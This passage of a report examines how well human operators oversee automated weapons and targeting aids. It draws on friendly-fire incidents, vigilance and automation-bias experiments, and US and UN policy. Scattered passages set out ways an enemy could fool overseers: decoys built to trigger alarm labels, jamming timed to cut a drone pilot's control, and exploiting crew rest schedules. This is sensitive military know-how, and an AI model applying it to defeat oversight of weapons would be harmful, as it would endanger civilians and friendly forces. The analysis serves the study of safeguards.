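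Within about a minute, Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18. The pilot accelerated, the missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire, and nobody died in the incident.

The investigators attributed the decision to fire to Hodges, so a person was in the loop. The published findings describe no enemy deception, but the Houthis launched real cruise missiles that night, which made it easy to believe that another was coming.

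### What a missing reply is worth

The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new watch did not know the IFF system was faulty. Investigators also blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This belief matters because a missing IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is not friendly only if the equipment would have shown a friendly aircraft's reply.

In a hypothetical example, one unidentified track in ten is a cruise missile and the rest are friendly jets. Missiles never answer an IFF query. If the equipment works well, friendly jets fail to answer only 2% of the time, so a track that does not answer has about an 85% chance of being a missile. If a fault hides half of all friendly replies, that chance falls to about 18%.

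The crew could have made a worse mistake by treating the missing Link 16 identity as a second, independent sign of a missile. If each system failed 2% of the time, independently of the other, silence from both would raise the chance of a missile above 99%. If a single fault hid half of the friendly jets from both systems, the chance would be only about 18%. A crew that believes every friendly aircraft has landed also has no innocent explanation left for an unknown track near the carrier.

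*Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. In the Patriot crews' error in 2003, the software supplied a wrong hostile label, whereas Gettysburg's screens labelled the jets "unknown" and the crew itself decided that they were missiles. In Meyer's terms, this is closer to misplaced reliance than to compliance, because people inferred too much from the system's failure to identify the jets.

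The case also weakens CSET's contrast between the Army's trust in automation and the Navy's trust in people, because sailors on at least this ship trusted equipment that had been failing for weeks.

### Signs that the jets were friendly

The investigators found that watch-keepers across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" (Task & Purpose, *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*). The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly.

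Press accounts of the investigation identify only some of these data points. At 11:25 p.m., the strike group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us."

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy released its report. Citing unnamed sources, Eyer wrote that an operator on Gettysburg had received a correct encrypted IFF reply from the jet. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when it detected the jet again, someone labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the ship's software.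 On the carrier, a woman said over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not insist.

These claims come from unnamed sources, and the published findings do not confirm them in detail, though they fit parts of what investigators later found. Eyer blamed software that delayed IFF replies, Link 16 positions and electronic-warfare reports, and the investigation lists faults in IFF and Link 16. Navy officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident fixing faults in Aegis.

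These software faults made the error likely, but the crew still had a chance to catch it. Eyer calls the shoot-down "inevitable" because of the faults, which goes too far even on his own account. He describes at least three people who knew or could have known that the jet was friendly, and any of them might have prevented the shot by speaking up more forcefully.

### Why nobody stopped the second shot

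Navy strike groups use "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander acts unless a superior objects. Gettysburg's captain therefore did not need approval for each shot, and the admiral's staff on the carrier oversaw the ship as an operator on the loop oversees a weapon.

Marine Corps Times reports that for almost five minutes after the first word of the engagement, the battle watch captain, the officer then supervising the strike group's operations, gave no order to cease fire, hold fire or break off the engagement. Gettysburg had fired its second missile within about a minute. The investigators thought the admiral in charge should have prevented that shot. To do so, he or his staff would have had to notice the error, accept that it was one and get an order through in well under a minute. They would have had a better chance of preventing the first shot, because some of the evidence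 existed before the ship fired.

Calls to cease fire went out, but people on Gettysburg ignored them or did not hear them. The carrier and Gettysburg also gave the aircrews conflicting information.

People on different ships had different information, whereas the two people in a Patriot van share a display. The errors people made on different ships were therefore partly independent, and some of them were right. But a correct observation on the carrier could not help until it reached the person with authority to stop firing.

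The Navy calls the missing behaviour "forceful backup", meaning that anyone who sees a mistake speaks up and keeps speaking until someone responds. That is harder among people who have rarely worked together, and Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had also cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days. One strike group official told investigators that they "never really got a chance to learn from the integration" because they had to keep moving down a list of tasks.

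### Fatigue, the change of watch and blame

There is little evidence that fatigue contributed. According to Business Insider, the investigation noted that fatigue may have played a role, and Task & Purpose quotes a reference to "physiological and psychological factors" that may have made it harder for the watch to understand what was happening. Neither article gives figures for sleep or time on duty. The Navy's clearest finding about fatigue in these reports concerns a different accident, in which tired sailors cut corners while maintaining the carrier's landing gear.

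The ordinary vigilance decrement is also a poor explanation for errors by people who had just come on watch, though they could still have been short of sleep. For them, the change of watch looks more important. Rotation brings in fresher operators, but they have to learn in a few minutes which systems have failed, which aircraft are still out and which reports to distrust. On Gettysburg, the most important of these facts did not reach the new team.

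The investigators called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and put most of the blame on the captain. They also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that his team could not help him regain his grasp of the situation. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk the strike group had built up from faulty equipment and limited proficiency.

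Hodges left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour, while Marine Corps Times says the Navy relieved him. The Navy has not said publicly whom it disciplined, so other crews cannot tell whether it treated the case mainly as one captain's bad decision or as a failure of the whole strike group.

### A drone that raised no alarm

Gettysburg's crew fired at something harmless, but no US crew fired at the Iranian drone that struck a US command post at Port Shuaiba, Kuwait, on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The drone killed six soldiers and wounded more than 30 others.

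Alarms sent soldiers in Kuwait to their bunkers at 7 a.m. At about 9:38, a loudspeaker announced an "all clear", and they took off their helmets and went back to work. An Iranian drone came through the roof just before 10. The Associated Press (AP) obtained the Army's report on 2 December 2026, and The Straits Times published its account in *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). According to the report, neither radar "or other defensive measures" had detected the drone, and no alarm sounded before it hit.

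*Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (Anews, 2026) cites a person familiar with the findings, who told The Washington Post that "none of the sensors picked it up" and that the jet-powered Shahed had dived vertically onto the building.

These accounts do not suggest that an operator overlooked the drone, and they mention no decoys or false signals. The drone escaped detection, and if no sensor picked it up, even a fully alert crew had no track to judge. Because the defence never reached a decision to fire, the case cannot show whether automatic or manual control would have worked better.

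People did act on missing information when it came to the "all clear". Silence from a sensor is reassuring only about threats that the sensor can detect. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that a ballistic missile is on its way and a 10% chance that a drone is. If the sensors would detect 95% of missiles but only 20% of drones, silence lowers the chance of a missile to about 0.6% and the chance of a drone only to about 8%. A single "all clear" can therefore be sound for one weapon and nearly worthless for another. The soldiers could not have stayed in their bunkers forever, so someone had to accept some risk.

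Accounts differ on how well US forces had prepared for drones. The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to protect the soldiers and that US bases in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones, but one soldier told the investigators that the port had "no air defence that I was aware of". The AP had earlier reported that the only US air defence supporting the port was a Patriot system near another base, which was poorly suited to shooting down drones. Survivors say commanders ignored warnings that the port was vulnerable.

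Military briefers told the families that the drone used "new, advanced technology" that was "undetectable" at the time. The AP, in ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026), notes that Russia has used similar drones against Ukraine, so the type was not entirely new. A shortage of suitable sensors at the port could explain the missed detection equally well.

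The inquiry recommended no disciplinary action. A US official said it was meant to establish the facts of the attack, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different kind of investigation. The lack of punishment is therefore weak evidence that nobody made a mistake. The Army also blacked out more than 50 of the report's nearly 400 pages.

### Other mistaken shots

Counting only shoot-downs misses some of the errors. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea mistook a US MQ-9 Reaper drone for an enemy and fired missiles at it. No overseer corrected the error in time, but Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

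Pilots make similar mistakes. In 2026 a Kuwaiti pilot misidentified three US F-15E fighters and shot them down. Because the error was a pilot's, the incident is limited evidence about people who supervise automated weapons, but it shows that replacing the machine with a human does not remove the risk.

Investigators are also considering friendly fire in the loss of a US F-16 over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The pilot survived. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that US officials had not ruled out Iranian fire or mechanical failure. One official told CNN that near misses between friendly forces "have been common" in the strait, because aircraft have to get close to drones and missiles to defend against them. If so, counting only lost aircraft would badly underestimate how often people misidentify friends. The remark also suggests that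 flying close enough to look at a target can create confusion as well as resolve it.

### Approving a machine's output

Outside air defence, people increasingly decide whether to act on targets or reports that software helped produce. They may have hours to decide, but they can depend on the data just as much as an air-defence crew with one minute does.

The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli military system that the journalist Yuval Abraham described in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender used surveillance data to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. They said the army approved the system for wide use even though it had checked a sample and found that about 10% of the names were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person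 was a man.

The Israeli military disputes this. It says that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides therefore agree that the system exists, but the claims about how much the analysts checked and how often they were wrong rest on the officers' testimony.

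If that testimony is right, the review could not have caught most of the errors. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. But the main problem was what the officer checked, and spending two minutes on the same check would hardly have helped. Confirming that the target was a man could expose an error only if the software had picked out a woman. It could not show that the software had confused a man with a militant who had the same name or had previously owned his phone, and Abraham's sources described both kinds of mistake.

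Lavender recommended people as targets and the military decided whether to attack them, so it was not an autonomous weapon. The reported errors also did not require deception. But an enemy who learned which patterns the software looked for could try to produce them deliberately, for example by passing phones to other people, and a reviewer who checked only the target's sex would not notice.

In September 2026, CNN reported that an AI-assisted report had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Humans ran the operation, and no autonomous weapon chose the target. A written report can hide uncertainty more easily than a radar display can, because a radar track may visibly flicker or disappear, while a fluent paragraph reads the same whether or not its source is reliable. Each officer who passes the report on may also assume that an earlier reader has checked it. One advantage of a boarding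 party over a missile is that commanders can recall it until it reaches the ship.

Outdated data can mislead reviewers in the same way, as in the 2026 strike that hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. A record of a building's use may have been correct when someone entered it but wrong by the day of the attack. This mistake can happen without AI and without anyone falsifying data. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because intelligence databases still listed the embassy at its former address. The databases that should have exposed the error also lacked the correct address, so checking them wrongly confirmed the target.

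Comparing a proposed target with the database that produced it is therefore not an independent check. To discover that a building has become a school, the reviewer needs newer evidence, such as a recent image, and a reason to look for it. Faster software does not update the records, and it can leave reviewers less time to check how old they are.

### Jammed links in Ukraine

In Ukraine, operators' workload and electronic jamming have pushed armed forces towards more autonomy. Air-defence crews often have only seconds to act. Attack-drone pilots often lose their video and control links to jamming just as the drones near their targets.

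Developers have responded with software that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot selects a target, and the drone then follows it without the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. If that is roughly right, units under heavy jamming have a strong reason to adopt the software. But the figure measures only whether drones reach the chosen target, so it doesn't show how often pilots choose correctly.

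The pilot of such a drone is in the loop when selecting the target. After the link fails, the pilot is neither in the loop nor on it, because they can no longer see the drone's video or call off the attack. If the software loses a military truck behind some trees and locks on to a civilian one, the pilot may learn of the error only from another drone's camera, if at all.

Jamming therefore encourages armed forces to buy weapons that can finish an attack alone, and during an attack it can determine when the human loses control. An enemy could let the pilot select a decoy, then jam the link before the drone gets close enough for the pilot to recognize it as a decoy.

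## Which remedies have been tested, and do they work?

Armed forces can try to reduce operators' errors by changing their working conditions, displays, procedures or training. The evidence is strongest for rest and supervision, which keep operators attentive, and weakest for training operators to detect deception. None of the trials described below included an enemy who knew about the remedy and adapted to it.

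### Rest, supervision and pairs

The US Army ran 14 experiments on alertness at Fort Bliss, Texas, in 1961 and 1962. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes the method. About 600 National Guard trainees sat in soundproof booths and watched a circle of 20 red lamps that lit one after another, about four a second. The trainees pressed a button when a lamp failed to light in its turn. A lamp failed 6 to 24 times an hour, or at most once in 600 turns, which made the signals much rarer than in most laboratory studies.

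Rest breaks worked well. Trainees who left the booth for ten minutes after each half-hour kept an almost constant detection rate over three half-hour periods, while those who worked without a break got worse. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01) at both 24 and 6 signals an hour.

Supervision also reduced errors. A lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant visited each supervised trainee about four times in 135 minutes and pointed out missed signals. These trainees made about 36% as many errors as trainees left alone, and the visitor's rank made no significant difference. The visitor always stayed until a signal appeared, so a visit was a hint that one was coming. But the trainees faced about 27 signals, so hints about a few of them cannot explain most of the improvement.

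Two trainees who could tell each other about signals caught more between them than one trainee did alone, and this advantage lasted for 90 minutes. When partners could talk about anything except the signals, their individual scores were not significantly better than those of people working alone. The pairs probably did better mainly because each signal had two chances of being noticed.

Lights that showed trainees whether they had caught or missed a signal made no significant difference. Paying trainees 20 cents for each detection and deducting 20 cents for each miss helped for only the first 20 minutes. When the payments stopped, those trainees did worse than trainees who had never received any.

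Adding artificial signals did not help either, but these were a bright light and a loud tone, which nobody could confuse with a missing lamp. Bergum and Lehr note that earlier studies found a benefit when the artificial signals looked like real ones. An air-defence unit could put realistic false tracks on its screens, but it would have to make sure that nobody fired because of one or dismissed a real attacker as a test.

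Later trials have been less encouraging. Aghaei, Burns and Morita (2011), in *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators*, tested 98 people on a 40-minute monitoring task. Half watched a screen for a bar that appeared slightly more briefly than usual, and half listened for a slightly shorter burst of noise. Some wore a belt that vibrated at intervals during the last ten minutes. The vibrations did not help, and some wearers said they could hardly feel them.

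A five-minute break after half an hour significantly improved detection among the listeners but not among those watching the screen. Weapon operators work mostly from screens, so short breaks may not help them. However, the study was half finished and each group had only about 12 people, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

An enemy who learns when crews rest or change over can attack at those times. Staggered breaks at irregular hours would make this harder, but crews can lose information at each handover, as happened on Gettysburg.

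### Showing the machine's reasoning

Operators may be better at spotting a machine's wrong recommendations if they can see the reasoning behind them. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports a US Army Research Laboratory experiment in which 60 people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles. Over three missions, software recommended 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Participants also searched camera feeds for threats and read messages from a commander, some of which reported that a danger on the original route had passed.

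| What the software showed | Wrong recommendations accepted (out of 6) | Correct recommendations rejected (out of 12) | Trust in the software (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

People accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong recommendations when they were given a reason for them. They did not reject significantly more good ones, so they had not simply become more sceptical. A reason such as fog on the road probably helped because people could compare it with the commander's messages.

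Adding the age of the information undid about 70% of this gain. Wright and colleagues suggest that people had no clear rule for when a report was too old to trust, and that this ambiguity encouraged complacency. Neither a questionnaire nor eye-tracking showed a significant overall difference in workload between the groups, although the researchers had expected the extra text to increase it. The people who trusted the software most were not the ones who used it best, so surveys of trust would have been misleading.

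When participants in a second experiment also received information about the alternative route, showing them the software's reasoning had little effect on how often they accepted wrong advice. How much an explanation helps therefore seems to depend on what else the operator knows.

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested displays for a ground robot that accompanies soldiers. The 45 students were divided into three groups. One saw the robot's current status, another also saw its reasoning, and the third saw both along with projections and uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in workload or in how well they understood what the robot was doing. Trust rose during the experiment only in the group that saw reasoning without projections. With about 15 people per group, this is weak evidence against showing uncertainty, but it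 gives designers little reason to assume that more information helps.

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept advice. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a replica of a real AI targeting aid. They tended to distrust its advice, especially when an attack might cause heavy collateral damage, and explanations reduced this distrust. The West Point cadets had also followed wrong advice less often than the public. An explanation could help people who reject too much good advice, but if it makes them equally more willing to accept good and bad advice, they will reject good advice less often and follow bad advice more often.

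Sensor deception weakens this remedy, because the software will base its explanation on the false data. If an enemy makes a decoy fly like a missile, the display may correctly show that the track has a missile's speed and height, which gives the operator a convincing reason to believe the decoy is a missile. Explanations are more useful when the software has drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate data. If the Patriot display in 2003 had listed the features that made the Tornado look like an anti-radiation missile, the crew might have realised that a jet coming in to land has the same features.

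### Graded alarms

A graded alarm shows how strong the evidence is, so a busy crew can check the most likely threats first. In the earlier example of 1,000 tracks, the system raised 59 alarms, of which 9.5 were real. Suppose it reserves a "probable" label for tracks that pass a stricter threshold, which only 0.5% of harmless tracks reach. If the system distinguishes hostile from harmless tracks as well as before, about 76% of hostile tracks would reach that threshold.

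| | Hostile | Harmless | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probable" alarms | 7.6 | 5.0 | 61% |
| "Possible" alarms | 1.9 | 44.6 | 4% |

If the crew has time to check only 30 alarms, it would find about five of the attackers by checking in random order. With the same sensors, it would find about eight by starting with the "probable" alarms.

This is a calculation, not a trial result, and it assumes that people keep checking the "possible" alarms. They might not, since many of the students in Manzey and colleagues' study ignored alarms that were rarely true. An enemy who knows the system could also get the crew to check decoys first, by designing the decoys to trigger the "probable" label and disguising real attackers so that they are labelled "possible".

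### Judging before the machine does

Some procedures require operators to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This stops them from relying on the machine's answer instead of looking at the evidence, and it makes disagreements visible.

In the earlier example, the operator judges 80% of tracks correctly and the machine 95%, with independent errors. They disagree on 23% of tracks, which include four-fifths of the machine's mistakes. If the crew checks every disagreement against a perfectly reliable third source, the share of tracks it gets wrong falls from 5% to 1%. The procedure works much less well if the crew always sides with the operator, because the machine is right in most disagreements.

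Having people make their own judgement before they see a machine's does not always stop them from deferring to it. Everyone in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments answered first, and most still changed their answers when a robot disagreed at random. But no comparison group saw the robot's answer first, so judging first may have helped somewhat.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares ways of using human help on questions unrelated to weapons. The AI got 46 of 122 low-confidence questions right and 76 wrong. Seeing the AI's two leading answers made people much more accurate on the questions it had got right, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on those it had got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. Hiding the AI's answer may therefore protect people's judgement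 better than revealing it after they give an opinion.

Incentives may also help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested a new incentive scheme on 180 people and reported that it significantly reduced over-reliance on AI advice. Bergum and Lehr's payments had only a brief effect, but they rewarded trainees for noticing signals, not for using advice well. Neither result shows how rewards would affect crews whose own lives are at risk.

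The main drawback of judging first is that it takes time. At 30 seconds a track, one operator can judge only ten tracks in five minutes. An enemy who sends more than that can force the crew to leave tracks unjudged or abandon the procedure.

### A second reviewer

Requiring a second person to approve a shot works best when the two people make different mistakes. In Bergum and Lehr's experiments, trainees who shared a booth but worked separately tended to get similar scores, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.77. They were not passing each other signals, so being together may have affected how hard both tried.

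A second person can still help when partners have similar scores. Suppose each partner misses 10% of signals in half of all pairs and 30% in the other half. If the partners' misses are otherwise independent, both will miss the same signal 5% of the time, compared with 4% if everyone missed 20%.

A shared false display does much more damage. Suppose each reviewer accepts 20% of false tracks, and half of those accepted tracks look so perfect on the screen that every reviewer accepts them. Two reviewers will then both accept about 11% of false tracks, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent. A third reviewer reduces this to about 10%, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below that. Catching the remaining tracks requires a different source of data, such as a camera or another type of radar.

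The reviewer must also reach a conclusion without hearing the operator's. Otherwise the second opinion may only repeat the first, as may have happened aboard the USS Vincennes with the false report that the aircraft was descending.

A second approval can also stop correct shots. If each of two people independently vetoes 10% of shots at real attackers, requiring both to approve will block 19% of those shots. That may be acceptable near an airliner route but not during a missile raid. An enemy could exploit the rule by jamming the link between the reviewers or by creating enough doubt that one of them refuses.

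The US Army considered a larger change after the 2003 shoot-downs. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a plan to move firing decisions from the two people in the van to a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters. The center would resemble the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser and give its staff a wider air picture.

The Army still had to show that the center could decide in time. Hawley puts the time available in the Tornado case at less than 10 seconds, although the British inquiry put it at about a minute. Vincennes and Gettysburg both had combat information centers when they mistakenly shot down aircraft, so a larger team with more screens is not enough to prevent such errors.

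### Training crews for surprises

The Army Research Laboratory's investigation of the Patriot shoot-downs became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. Its two main recommendations, made in October 2004, were to redesign the system so that soldiers really made the firing decisions and to train crews to a much higher standard. The Defense Science Board soon called for similar changes, including practice with "unbriefed surprises".

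Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, explain that replaying the events of 2003 would not be enough, because the next failure might look different. Crews need varied practice in recognising that something is wrong and working out what to do, and they need to avoid both "blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust". After Vincennes, the Navy spent more than ten years on research and likewise concluded that crews should practise adapting to ambiguous situations as teams.

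The Army had a chance to apply these lessons in 2005 and 2006, when a unit prepared to test new Patriot software. According to Hawley, the unit completed its training events without reaching the required level of performance. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that cause them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The Army's evaluators concluded that the existing training standard did not fully prepare operators for the demands of the new software. These problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

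Hawley's account suggests why the lessons were hard to put into practice. Testers concentrated on hardware and software and treated soldiers' performance as secondary, something questionnaires could cover. Officials often called human errors isolated training problems that units could fix later, but most were never fixed. Developers had also expected automation to reduce the need for training, but it made the operator's job harder to learn.

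The project led to new training methods, but nobody compared otherwise similar crews with and without them. It is therefore better evidence of what prevents reform than of how many shoot-downs the reform would prevent. CSET has since recommended qualification standards for how well users understand an automated system, but these are also untested.

Laboratory work gives some support for training people with automation that sometimes fails. In Parasuraman and colleagues' 1993 experiment, people caught more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing. But the reliability changed during the task itself, so the result does not show that a few failures in training would keep a crew alert months later.

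### Training people to detect deception

*The Effect of Contextual-Based Training on Artifact-Based Deception Detection* (Autrey, 2001), an Air Force thesis, tested a more specific kind of training. In two 20-minute simulations, 32 graduate students played air-defence commanders. They decided which aircraft to shoot down and pressed a button to report discrepancies in their information. About half of the tracks contained a discrepancy.

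Between the simulations, some students learned to look for conflicts between sources, such as a radar report that disagreed with the network. Others learned to count the messages about each track, since a genuine one should produce one to three. A third group learned both methods, and a control group received no training.

| Training | Discrepancies reported before training | Discrepancies reported after training |
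|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between sources | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Wrong number of messages | 19.5% | 28.0% |
| Both | 21.6% | 17.3% |
| None | 15.6% | 23.2% |

No trained group did significantly better than the control group, and the students taught to look for conflicts did worse, though this difference was only marginally significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These students had reported the same low share of discrepancies before the training, so it probably did not harm them.

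The experiment was too flawed to show that such training cannot work. Each group had only seven to nine students, who answered just over half of the questions about their training correctly. Some did not understand the reporting button or stopped using it because nothing happened when they pressed it. Several simulations crashed. The game also deducted points while a hostile aircraft was in the area, so students could identify enemies by watching their score.

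Even so, the best group reported only 28% of the discrepancies, close to the 25% of manipulated data that the best participants found in Biros and colleagues' field experiment. An enemy who knew of a rule about the number of messages could also easily defeat it by sending two. Comparing sources would be harder to exploit, but it takes longer and works only if the enemy does not control every source.

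### Matching the remedy to the problem

Regular rest, supervision and a second watcher are the best-supported remedies for inattention. The most promising remedies for over-trust are giving operators reasons they can check and hiding the machine's answer until they have made their own judgement, though only a few experiments support each. Rest would have done little for the crew in the Tornado incident, whose main problem was not inattention. Paying closer attention to a decoy may only make a crew more certain that it is real.

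No remedy has yet worked reliably in a test against deliberate deception. Automated attack detectors help with the attacks they detect, but can leave operators unprepared for those they miss. The most promising approach is to give a second reviewer a source of data that the enemy would find hard to falsify, and enough time to use it. In the Duke experiment, a trustworthy camera worked well as such a source, but only after people had received a notice identifying which drone to check.

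## How reliable a safeguard is human oversight, and what do the rules assume?

Rules that put a person in charge of an autonomous weapon usually assume that the person will catch most of its mistakes. The share that get through is a simple product:

wrongful engagements that get through = P(machine wrong) × P(operator misses the error, given that the machine is wrong)

The machine is "wrong" here when it proposes to engage something it should not, and the operator "misses" the error when they let the engagement go ahead.

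### When the machine and the operator fail together

Suppose the machine is wrong in 2% of the engagements it proposes in ordinary conditions, and the operator misses 10% of those errors. Wrongful engagements then go ahead in 0.2% of proposals. Now suppose a deception fools both the sensors and the operator, so that the machine is wrong 20% of the time and the operator misses 70% of its errors. Wrongful engagements then go ahead in 14% of proposals, seventy times the ordinary rate.

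These numbers are invented, but a 70% miss rate is plausible. The best participants in Biros and colleagues' field experiment missed 75% of the false data. People in the Duke experiment missed only 22% of real attacks, but they were told which drone to check.

The total rises so steeply because the same false signal raises both numbers. A planner who tested the software against deception but the crew only in ordinary conditions would multiply 20% by 10% and expect 2%, a seventh of the true figure.

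Operators also veto correct engagements. Suppose they wrongly veto 5% of these in ordinary conditions and 15% under deception, when they are less sure what to believe. For every 1,000 engagements that the machine proposes:

| | Ordinary conditions | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong | 20 | 200 |
| Wrongful engagements stopped | 18 | 60 |
| Wrongful engagements that get through | 2 | 140 |
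| Correct engagements wrongly vetoed | 49 | 120 |

In ordinary conditions, the operator blocks 49 correct shots to stop 18 wrongful ones, which is worthwhile if a wrongful shot is at least 2.7 times as bad as a lost correct one. Under deception, the operator blocks 120 correct shots to stop 60 wrongful ones, so a wrongful shot need only be twice as bad. In this example, the operator is much less reliable under deception but slightly more worth having, because there are many more errors to catch. If deception made the operator block 30% of correct shots, a wrongful shot would have to be at least four times as bad, and the operator would be less worth having than in ordinary conditions.

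A good average record is little evidence of how overseers perform under deception. If deception affects one engagement in a hundred, the overall rate of wrongful engagements is about 0.34%, which looks excellent, but about 41% of the wrongful engagements are those involving deception. A unit could have one wrongful engagement in 500 ordinary ones, as expected, and then expect seven in a single raid of 50 engagements involving deception.

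### The US directive

The main US policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. In July, Tan (2026) was still calling for updated definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which suggests that no new version of the directive had appeared by then.

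The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander who decides where and when to switch on an automatic weapon, and what it may attack, could satisfy the directive.

The directive also requires realistic testing of whether a weapon works as intended against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. This comes close to requiring tests under deception, but it applies only to the weapon. For the people overseeing it, the directive calls for training and for controls that trained operators can readily understand, but it sets no limit on the share of errors they may miss. A tester could treat the crew as part of the weapon and try to deceive both, but one who tested only the software could also claim to have followed the directive.

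The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some weapons that an operator supervises, including those that defend occupied bases and crewed ships against sudden or saturation attacks, though these weapons still need testing. Such attacks leave operators the least time to find an error, and the exemption removes one occasion for senior officials to ask how often operators find errors.

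US targeting doctrine, a separate document, may be moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones, in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. In the terms used here, that is a move from having a human in the loop to having one on the loop. The revision also says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

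### The UN decision

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that bans or restricts weapons that strike indiscriminately or cause excessive injury. On 21 November 2026, its member states agreed in Geneva to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The month before, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists accuse Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

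The November decision therefore puts no duties on operators yet. In September, the same treaty's members adopted by consensus a non-binding text that is a better guide to what may follow. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that Washington wanted that text to be flexible about how people exercise judgment.

The *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the treaty's group of governmental experts on these weapons (GGE on LAWS), gives more detail. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit what types of targets a weapon can engage alone, for how long, over what area and how many times, and ensure that people can deactivate it in time. They should also test weapons, including in realistic simulations, train operators, give them understandable displays, and prevent automation bias "as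 much as possible". The draft does not mention deception or specify how well an operator must perform.

Later changes made the text less demanding. The December 2025 draft asked states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limitations "are understood". In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the final week of talks, the chair says he changed this to ensuring that these *can* be understood, because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. A clear manual might meet that standard even if nobody on duty had learned what it says.

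By August, the draft also called for testing in "realistic and variable" environments and for weapons that were predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the report that the group adopted in September as "significantly watered down". In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, the group's chair says that the adopted text still requires control and human judgment. Austria's delegate complains that the group deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

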